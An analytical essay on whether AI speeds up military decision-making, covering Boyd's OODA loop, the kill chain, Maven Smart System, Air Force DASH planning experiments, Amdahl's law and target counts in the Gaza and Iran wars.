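# Speed in AI-Driven Companies and Armed Forces, and Its Effect on Military and Strategic Competition

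## Five kinds of speed in military and strategic competition

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time they need to notice an event, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Many of their leaders expect the saved time to decide contests between rivals. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, wrote in its January AI strategy that "speed wins".

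For that to be true, four conditions must hold at once. AI has to speed up the step that was delaying the rest; getting a report in a minute instead of an hour doesn't help if it then waits a day for a signature. The quicker decision has to be about as good as the slower one. The opponent has to be unable to match the pace or to make it irrelevant by hiding, dispersing or fooling the sensors. And the faster side has to use the time gained to deprive the opponent of something it values. Whether these conditions hold depends a good deal on which process is meant, because "speed" covers at least five, and the slowest takes about ten million times as long as the quickest.

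### Five timescales

A single engagement, such as a missile closing on a ship or a city, lasts seconds and leaves the defenders no time to confer. White (2026), of the US Army War College, cites the Aegis system on warships, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as defences whose software predicts where the incoming threat will be and fires on its own. People make their decision earlier, when they set the conditions for firing. Navies have relied on guns like the Phalanx since the 1980s, so machine speed in single engagements is older than the present wave of AI.

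Targeting and planning take minutes to days. According to the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets for one 24-hour period. When a target appears unexpectedly, they may have to do the same work in minutes, which the Air Force calls dynamic targeting.

Adapting to an enemy's countermeasures takes weeks to months. For example, when one side learns to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the other builds drones that can work without the link. White reports that small attack drones in Ukraine now use onboard AI to complete the last part of an attack under heavy jamming. Countermeasures to these drones are presumably already in development.

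Fielding a new technology takes months to years, even when it already works. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) reported that one official expected the goal to take until about 2010. General John Jumper, who ran the service's combat command, thought that the main tools were already in use and that the remaining work was to connect them and cut needless steps, which would make a good part of the delay organisational.

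The last kind is the speed of research, which takes years. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software flew a modified fighter, the X-62A, against human pilots. After a result like that, the process of getting new aircraft to squadrons still has to begin.

These ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates, and for the three longer processes they are little more than rough categories. They are useful because each fast process depends on what a slower one has supplied. White points out that predictive models learn from historical data, so a creative enemy can exploit this by doing something new. An air defence system that reacts in one second will then keep reacting quickly but wrongly until someone retrains it.

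### Boyd's loop

Most discussion of speed in war uses the vocabulary of John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who flew fighters in Korea and played a large part in designing the F-15 and F-16. In retirement he attacked, among other things, weapons programmes that took over twenty years. He published almost nothing, and his theory survives mainly in briefing slides, which Air University Press issued as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

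The OODA loop is Boyd's model of the decision cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot sees another aircraft (observation), works out what it is and what it will probably do next (orientation), chooses a turn (decision) and makes it (action). The pilot then has something new to observe, and the cycle repeats. Boyd advised that, to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's loop, so that the adversary can no longer form an accurate picture of events. Tempo is the rate at which a force acts relative to its opponent. Boyd wanted to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", so slowing the adversary with a jammer, a decoy or a cut cable serves his aim as well as speeding up one's own side with a fast computer.

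Boyd also thought that speed could do harm. His briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition; last known printed version May 1987) calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation here means the images and impressions of the world that people bring to a situation, which come from heredity, culture, past experience and present circumstances. A staff with the wrong picture looks in the wrong places, and faster equipment will not correct that. Boyd began the briefing by complaining that the military's response to a run of failures, including the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, was more sensors, computers and satellites. His remedy was to put commanders and subordinates through so many of the same situations that they hardly needed to explain themselves to one another. He wrote that rapidity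 without that harmony leads to confusion and ultimately to chaos.

Later users of Boyd's ideas kept the emphasis on speed and dropped much of the rest. Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* reports that most of the US services, except the Marine Corps, took only the four-step model into their doctrine. Tremblay, a Marine officer, complained in *Shaping and Adapting* that people had come to value absolute speed over relative speed. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, notes that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle, and the sketch Boyd did make in 1995 has many feedback paths.

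Advocates of military AI inherited the short version of Boyd's OODA loop. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, objected that they were losing sight of the quality and timing of decisions, and doubted that a model of one-on-one air combat scales up to strategy. Five years later, White still summarised Boyd's logic as running one's own loop faster than the adversary can run theirs. Frans Osinga, in a study of Boyd quoted at length in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), called this reading "not incorrect" because Boyd often suggested it. But Osinga argued that it leaves out learning, without which a side can react very fast and still be surprised every time.

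In *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, gives a deliberately extreme example in which side B has the faster loop. Side A spends months persuading B that an attack will come at one place, checks through its intelligence that B believes this, and strikes somewhere else. B responds at once in the wrong direction, and its speed carries it further from where it needs to be. Spinney concludes that A really had the "quicker" loop because it controlled the pace of events. The example shows that the side with the faster loop can lose, but Spinney's conclusion is harder to accept. If "quicker" describes whichever side had the advantage, it cannot explain how that side gained it. It seems better to keep "speed" for what a clock can measure and to treat initiative separately.

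### The kill chain

Boyd's loop is meant to fit any contest, while the kill chain covers only the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force divides it into six steps. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck.

1. Find. A drone, aircraft or satellite detects something that may be a launcher, in an area that commanders have told it to watch.
2. Fix. Analysts turn further sensors on the object, confirm what it is and establish its position precisely enough for a weapon.
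3. Track. Sensors follow the truck as it moves. If they lose it, the staff must go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
4. Target. The staff choose an effect and a weapon, check the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to people and property nearby, and obtain approval.
5. Engage. They confirm that the target is hostile, send the order to the crew or operator, and monitor the attack.
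6. Assess. They collect images and other evidence to learn whether the strike worked, and recommend another if it did not.

The Air Force notes that the fourth step can take the longest because it must satisfy so many requirements. Staffs save time by doing several steps in parallel, and an armed drone that spots its own target can find and fix it almost simultaneously. Over Kosovo in 1999, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could divert to photograph a new location and send the images to California for analysis. The results were forwarded to a command centre in Italy, which passed the target to aircraft already in the area. At best this took 12 minutes, and the generals wanted it done in under ten. Assessment was slower, because experts had to visit the sites to count the Serbian vehicles and guns that NATO had destroyed and work out which of the wrecks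 had been decoys.

The fourth step also includes checking whether a target still serves the commander's objectives, and this check is easy to rush. The Air Force warns that people caught up in the daily rhythm of strikes can slide into "blind target servicing", with no strategy to guide them. This may happen even when they are completing the chain quickly.

### Latency and throughput

A report that an office has become faster can mean lower latency, the time one item takes from start to finish, or higher throughput, the number of items completed in a given time. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains the difference with laundry. Washing takes 30 minutes and drying takes 60, so a student who finishes each load before starting the next needs 90 minutes per load. A second student refills the washer as soon as the previous load moves to the dryer. This student finishes a load every 60 minutes,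 so throughput is half again as high. But latency rises to 120 minutes, because each washed load waits 30 minutes for the dryer. A University of Washington lecture uses the same example to teach that the slowest stage sets the rate.

Air planners work in a similar way. They issue a tasking order every day, and each order covers one day but takes three or four days to prepare. They therefore have about five under way at once: one under assessment, one in execution and three at earlier stages. A new target still waits about three days for its place in the plan, unless it is urgent enough for dynamic targeting. More planners could fit more targets into each order without shortening that wait.

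Which measure matters depends on the target. Only latency matters when the target is a launcher that will drive away in 15 minutes, but throughput matters when there are several hundred fixed targets, such as bridges and depots.

### What makes an AI-driven organisation fast

An AI-driven organisation is a company, agency or military unit in which AI systems do much of the analysis, planning or production while people set aims and approve results. A headquarters that uses the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that NATO declared fully operational in August 2026, partly fits this definition.

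An AI-driven organisation can run many copies of one model at once, limited by computing power rather than by recruitment, as a human staff would be. The copies need no rest, so work that used to stop at the end of a shift continues overnight. They also read quickly. M.L.R. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), judges that AI can increasingly do the retrieval, comparison and synthesis behind a strategic assessment at speeds and scales well beyond unaided people. When one copy learns something useful, the organisation can pass it to all the others almost instantly through a shared memory or an updated model, whereas a human staff would need a training course. However, what a copy works out during a task reaches the others only if some system records it where they will read it.

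Quick reading cuts latency, while parallel copies mainly raise throughput, and only until the work reaches a person. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to turn an image into a proposed target, and a legal officer needs 20 minutes to review it. Together they complete two cases an hour, and each case takes 50 minutes from start to finish. If ten copies of a model replace the analyst and work at the same pace, they produce 20 proposals an hour, but the officer can review only three. Output rises by half, and the queue grows by 17 cases an hour, which is nearly six hours' work for the officer. Making the copies ten times faster would lengthen the queue without raising output further.

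Instant sharing also spreads mistakes as readily as lessons. If an enemy finds a decoy that fools one copy, it will fool all the others too, at least until the next update.

### When a faster process becomes a strategic shift

The strategic balance is rivals' relative ability to coerce, deter or defeat each other, so evidence that it has shifted must show a change in that relative ability. For example, a government might give way in a dispute it would previously have contested, or lose confidence that its forces could survive a first strike. An army might lose ground it used to be able to hold. Targets struck per day and hours saved in planning measure how fast one organisation works. They may help explain a shift in the balance, but they do not show that one has occurred.

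The change should also last after the opponent has had a chance to respond. An advantage that disappears once the other side buys similar software is useful in the meantime, but it alters the balance only briefly. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine, gives a reason to expect this levelling: AI puts sophisticated analysis within reach of many more organisations, so the ability to produce it may no longer set anyone apart.

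According to Spinney, the German ground forces in Normandy in 1944 had faster tactical loops than the more methodical Allies. But the Allies had persuaded Hitler that the landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and they knew from decoded German messages that he believed it. He held back his armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. The Germans' tactical speed later helped many of their troops escape encirclement at Falaise, but it did not undo the landing. Deception does not explain all of this, because the Allies also controlled the air, which slowed German operations. The Allies' intelligence advantage did not last. Six months later, the Germans organised their Ardennes offensive over secure land lines and took the Allies completely by surprise.

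## How AI shortens the targeting cycle, and which steps stay slow

Targeting is a good case for studying AI's effect on speed because the US military uses one AI system daily, the Maven Smart System, and has also run a series of timed experiments. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the system's users at more than 100,000 in September. In the experiments, the Air Force tested AI planning tools against its own staff. The reported gains in speed are very large for single steps but much smaller for several steps in a row.

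### A target's path through Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, after its drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System came out of that project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the system works. The example target here is again a missile launcher on a truck.

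The launcher first appears, if at all, in one of the data feeds: drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals or written reports. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 such sources to Maven. Before that, many sensors used their own data formats, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. That is an offhand estimate, but it suggests that much of the time saved comes from gathering the data faster.

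Computer-vision models then search the video and images for objects they have learned to recognise, and a yellow box appears around the truck on an analyst's screen. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. At that scale, comparing the software's speed with an analyst's means little, because people had mostly left this work undone.

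Next, a person looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, and says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. However, CSIS gives no error rates for the models or the people checking them.

Once an analyst has confirmed the launcher, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. In the Army's version, after a person approves, the software sends the target and the firing order directly to the artillery's command system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. The same feeds used to find the launcher then show what is left of it, and analysts record the damage.

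Using one system for all this work matters as much as any single algorithm. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave the number of earlier systems as "six, eight, ten".

Large language models are a later addition. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude went on to supply Maven's language functions. An analyst can ask the system questions in ordinary English or upload documents for analysis. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions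 and draft courses of action (proposed plans for a military task, from which a commander chooses). Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow procedure.

The speed figures for these layers come from officials. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has built Maven's vision models, told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold gain. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain if the two multiply. But CSIS does not report which part of the process the official was timing, or whether "faster" meant less time per target or more targets per day. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a larger claim, that AI tools can turn processes of hours "and sometimes even days into seconds". A day contains 86,400 seconds, so his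 claim is compatible with a tenfold or fiftyfold gain only if he meant individual steps in the process.

### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people and 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with software companies. Probasco studied the project in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing the list to lawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and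 worked with the developers to improve it.

Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

This compares staff numbers at roughly equal performance, so it doesn't show that the corps was faster than the 2003 cell. Probasco left out the details of the system because it was in operational use, so there are no published figures for targets per hour, minutes per target or mistakes. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was running an exercise against practice targets with satellites and networks that had improved for twenty years. The 20 staff presumably don't include the engineers, although at least 21 companies helped build the software. Sources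 also differ on the date. A later CSET study puts the result in 2022, and CSIS puts it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The result still matters. Even if a headquarters still needed a tenth of its former targeting staff, it could run more targeting cells or keep working after losing some of its people. But this is a gain in output per person, and it doesn't mean that targeting is a hundred times faster.

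Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If 20 people split these decisions and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If every decision had to go through one commander, that person would have 3.6 seconds for each.

### Timing AI planners against people

Since 2025, the Air Force has tested AI tools at two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and Air Force programmers write the tools alongside their future users, the battle managers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each sprint focuses on one small part of command and control, which the Air Force divides into 52 choices.

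In the first sprint, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that they made decisions seven times faster with the tools and found three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made errors about as often as people did. Practice from the first scenario may account for part of the gain.

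DASH-2, held in July 2025, tested tools that help crews choose a weapon for a target that has already been identified. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, built the tools, and tried them out in 45-minute simulations. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a machine took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three.

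That makes the machine 120 times faster. Yet in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described a sixteenfold gain. Neither outlet explains the difference. One of the battle managers also recalled that the unaided task took about ten minutes, not 16. The machines were clearly much faster, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

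Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of one that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, rates the tools' accuracy as on par with people's. It adds that 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 300 plans are sound, 90 are not, and no crew can read all 300 to find them. The tools did rank their suggestions, but the Air Force has not said how often the top few were sound, which is the figure that matters in practice.

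In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or the re-basing of aircraft from a damaged airfield. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes typically for people, and that they were "up to 90% faster". Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans. They saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). On these figures, the best tool planned both faster and better than people, which would meet one of the main conditions for speed to be worth having.

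Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure, on unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks, from about 20 pages of briefing documents they had just read. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's one-minute time doesn't include this preparation, which a real headquarters would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

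The 97 percent figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure describes people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The sprint also did not fully test the weakness Claude had described after DASH-2, because the simulation could not properly include weather and the organisers added its effects by hand. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, thought some of the machine's plans were about "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

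Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. In an account of the same work in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), planning has 12 further functions of its own.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these steps. One tool sorted incoming information to identify what was out there, a second matched weapons or other means to it, and a third produced courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. If he is right, each task still took around ten minutes, although the machines'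 share probably took seconds. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes another sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, but it reports no times.

### How much faster the whole can get

Sochia's ten minutes are what one would expect when software speeds up only part of a job. Computer engineers describe the effect with a formula known as Amdahl's law:

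Total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the new tool affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If the original time is 1, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the affected part now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new, or 1 / (1 − p + p/s). It can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes.

If gathering data took 97 percent of the time, as Cukor estimated, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole job about 33 times. A tenfold gain would require gathering data about 14 times faster, which is at least plausible. In DASH-3, by contrast, cutting one of the 13 steps of battle management from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by only about 7 percent, assuming all the steps took equally long.

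The air tasking cycle, which produces each day's tasking order and normally takes 72 hours, is a bigger test for AI. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026), traces the 72-hour timeline back to the Vietnam War and examines how a decision support system could help. Such software gathers data and proposes options but leaves the decision to a person, and the system the study envisions does not yet exist.

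| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Length | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Outside the study |
| Target list | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Replace scattered spreadsheets and slides with one shared record |
| Choosing weapons and assigning aircraft | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Gather the data for choosing weapons; schedule the aircraft |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Draft most of the documents |
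| From finished orders to first missions | 12 to 0 | 12 hours | Nothing proposed |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would accelerate steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. They don't list those steps, but the three middle stages add up to exactly 60. Suppose, as an illustration that doesn't come from their study, that all three became ten times faster. Then p is 60/72, or five-sixths, and s is 10. The total speed-up is 1 / (1/6 + 1/12), which is 4, and the cycle falls from 72 hours to 18. Even if the three stages took no time, the cycle would still take 12 hours.

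Even this estimate is too generous, because the stages overlap. Work on weapons starts 48 hours before the missions, while other staff are still finishing the target list. Together, the three middle stages run from 60 to 12 hours before the missions, so they take up 48 hours of the 72-hour cycle. Making them ten times faster would shorten the cycle to 28.8 hours, and no software for those stages could bring it below 24.

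The three stages would not all speed up equally. According to the study, software should do very well at assigning aircraft, since FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve similar scheduling problems every day. Assignment now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few, including human review. But AI probably can't reliably match weapons to targets and plan the attacks, the study concludes, and this work still needs experienced people. If it takes half of the 30-hour stage and doesn't get faster, a tenfold gain on everything else would leave a cycle of 31.5 hours, ignoring the overlap, which is still less than half the present one.

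Commanders may care less about the length of the cycle than about how late they can change targets. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which affects tankers, escorts and timings throughout the plan. Dynamic targeting can handle only a few urgent cases, because planners hold back a small number of aircraft for them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become important. Software that could rework the schedule quickly would have helped Franks even if every other stage had taken just as long.

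### Where the waiting moves

When one step becomes fast, work piles up at the next slow one. The CSET study identifies data about the military's own forces as the first such obstacle, and a bigger one than writing the software. In one of its examples, a scheduling program has to arrange for four long-range missiles to be delivered to a target. It finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but it can't tell whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, because the squadron keeps this information in its own files. Someone has to ask the squadron, so a plan that took seconds to compute is delayed until the squadron answers.

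Much of the information that planners need sits in spreadsheets, slides and people's heads. At practically every command Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system behind their targeting. Keeping scattered copies slows planning and is also dangerous. If a building moves from the target list to the no-strike list, a staff working from yesterday's file may still bomb it. The data's owners have reasons not to share it, such as the fear that others will misread it or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon made data sharing a priority twenty years ago and has since got much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, it has made little progress with more mundane facts, such as how many trucks are running or where the spare parts are. That may be starting to change. *Cameron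 Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that Maven now supports logistics and readiness work too.

Ammunition is the next constraint, because artillery that finds and hits targets faster also runs out of shells faster. To resupply it, staff have to forecast what each unit will fire, find out what it has left, order more and plan the delivery. They rely on stock reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. With good data, software could probably draft a delivery plan in minutes. The trucks would still take as long as before, and unlike commercial delivery trucks, they may have to drive off-road and through a war zone. Better planning can prevent a shortage at one battery while shells sit unused at another, but it can't fix an overall shortage.

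Aircraft set a similar limit. Squadrons usually promise planners a fixed number of flights per day, most with a general-purpose weapons load. If 100 flights are available tomorrow, finishing the plan 40 hours earlier doesn't add any. But it does let planners choose targets for those flights using more recent information, which matters most when the targets move.

The last step is human approval. In the study's version of the air tasking cycle, producing the orders becomes close to a "push-button operation" and takes only as long as people need to review and approve the result. The study warns that speeding up a process rarely brings much operational benefit unless the military also changes who decides, who validates and how people oversee the system. It also warns that leaders who see fast software may allow too little time and too few people for the judgements that remain, while automation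 bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking) makes those judgements easier to skip.

A single cycle routinely includes hundreds of targets. If one officer reviewed 300 of them for five minutes each, the review would take 25 hours, longer than the 18-hour cycle in the optimistic calculation. The military could appoint more reviewers, spend less time on each target, or let commanders approve whole categories at once.

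## Whether AI has sped up war: Gaza and Iran

The Air Force's experiments timed individual steps under controlled conditions. In a war, weapons run short, the enemy reacts, and someone has to decide when to stop. The wars most often cited as proof that AI has made war faster are Israel's in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the one the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

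"Faster" could mean that a force strikes more targets per day, that it spends less time on each target, or that the war ends sooner. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a force can strike more targets per day by adding staff, without spending less time on each one, and spending less time on each target may not end the war sooner.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two AI systems to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender rates people. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024 after interviewing six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on features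 that known members shared. They said that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The largest claimed gain in speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff. He said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza per year, and that during the 11-day war of May 2021 its new system produced 100 per day, about half of which Israel struck. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi was comparing days of war with mostly peaceful years.

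The number of strikes rose far less. By the military's figures, Israel hit about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 per day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it hit between 5,000 and 6,000, or about 100 to 120 per day. AI does not explain all of this fourfold increase. Israel had a much larger aim in 2023, which was to destroy Hamas. Abraham's sources also said that the military loosened its limits on harm to civilians and began bombing the homes of junior militants, a tactic it had previously reserved for senior commanders. These changes would have increased the number of targets whatever software the military used.

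One of Abraham's sources said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Before the war, officers had investigated such people one by one, which took much longer. But the 20 seconds cover only the approval. The military still had to locate the person, and Abraham reports that another system alerted officers when someone on the list came home. He does not say how long it took from marking a person to striking.

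The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine every target to verify that striking it would be lawful. The two accounts may be more compatible than they appear. A database that gathers the evidence on each person can also produce a ranked list, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long officers spent on it. Still, the 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and the military has not released records that could settle the question.

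The war in Gaza lasted two years, until the ceasefire of October 2025, which shows that a military can produce targets very quickly without making a war short. The war's length isn't evidence that AI prolonged the fighting, because Israel's aims were much larger than in 2014.

### Counting the targets in Iran

Counts of targets struck in Iran come mainly from US Central Command (CENTCOM). It reported 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 1,250 in the first 48, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's fact sheets on the campaign, which the US calls Operation Epic Fury, give about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 in the sheet of 6 April, on the eve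 of a ceasefire. Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) gives 12,300 as of 1 April.

| Days of the war | Total struck by the end | Average per day in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 February) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 3 to 13 | 6,000 | 432 |
| 14 to 29 | 11,000 | 313 |
| 30 to 33 | 12,300 | 325 |
| 34 to 38 (to 6 April) | 13,000 | 140 |

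Most of these totals are minimums, so the daily averages are rough, especially for the shortest periods, but the general pattern is clear. The first day was exceptional, and the average over all 38 days was about 340. CSIS judged in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the Americans had settled into a sustainable pace of 300 to 500 targets per day. The average had fallen to 273 by the last two weeks before the ceasefire, according to a later CSIS analysis cited in The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026).

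Press accounts of the same campaign differ, mostly because they count different things. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, puts the total at 13,000 after one month. Central Command had by then reported 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, so he may have mistaken the flights for targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give the right period, 38 days, but call the 13,000 "strikes". One target can take several bombs, so the number of strikes was probably higher.

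Kane and Chaudhry also write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The evidence for this is weaker than for the number of targets struck, 1,000, which is an official count. Kane and Chaudhry cite The Washington Post, but the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Post as reporting, from unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude "suggested hundreds of targets". AI could therefore have proposed anywhere from a few hundred targets to 1,000.

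The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw reports that Maven could process 5,000 targets per day after Palantir added language models, up from fewer than 100 per day before the military used AI. On average, US forces struck about 7 percent as many targets per day as Maven could process.

Central Command's totals don't include Israel's targets. According to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*, Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, added up both countries' claims and got about 4,000 targets in the first four days. The Americans had struck about 2,000 by then, so Israel had struck about half. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, puts the joint total after three weeks at more than 15,000 strikes. Central Command's sheets imply about 8,500 American targets by that date, so Israel's share would be a little over 40 percent if one strike roughly equals one target.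 Comparing the joint total with an earlier American campaign therefore means comparing two air forces with one.

### How much of the pace came from AI

Measuring AI's effect from a target count requires an estimate of what the same forces would have done without it. In its guide to Maven, CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But according to Bloomberg, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told reporters that the opening was nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. If US forces managed about half as much in 2003, without Maven, Maven can't have made strikes ten times as frequent. The old limit on processing was fewer than 100 targets per day, so CSIS seems to have reached its tenfold figure by dividing the number of strikes by the number of targets processed.

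Cooper's own comparison has problems too. The Economist, as reported by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, estimates that US forces flew about 1,300 offensive sorties (flights by single aircraft) on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. The United States and Israel together flew more than that on 28 February, with smaller forces. The Air Force Historical Foundation counts 1,200 combat sorties and 106 cruise missiles in the first 14 hours of the 1991 war. Air forces could therefore carry out first-day attacks of roughly this size 35 years ago, although they had many more aircraft. The 1991 coalition had 2,330, according to The History Reader's *Gulf War–Air Campaign*, and there were 1,801 in 2003, according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

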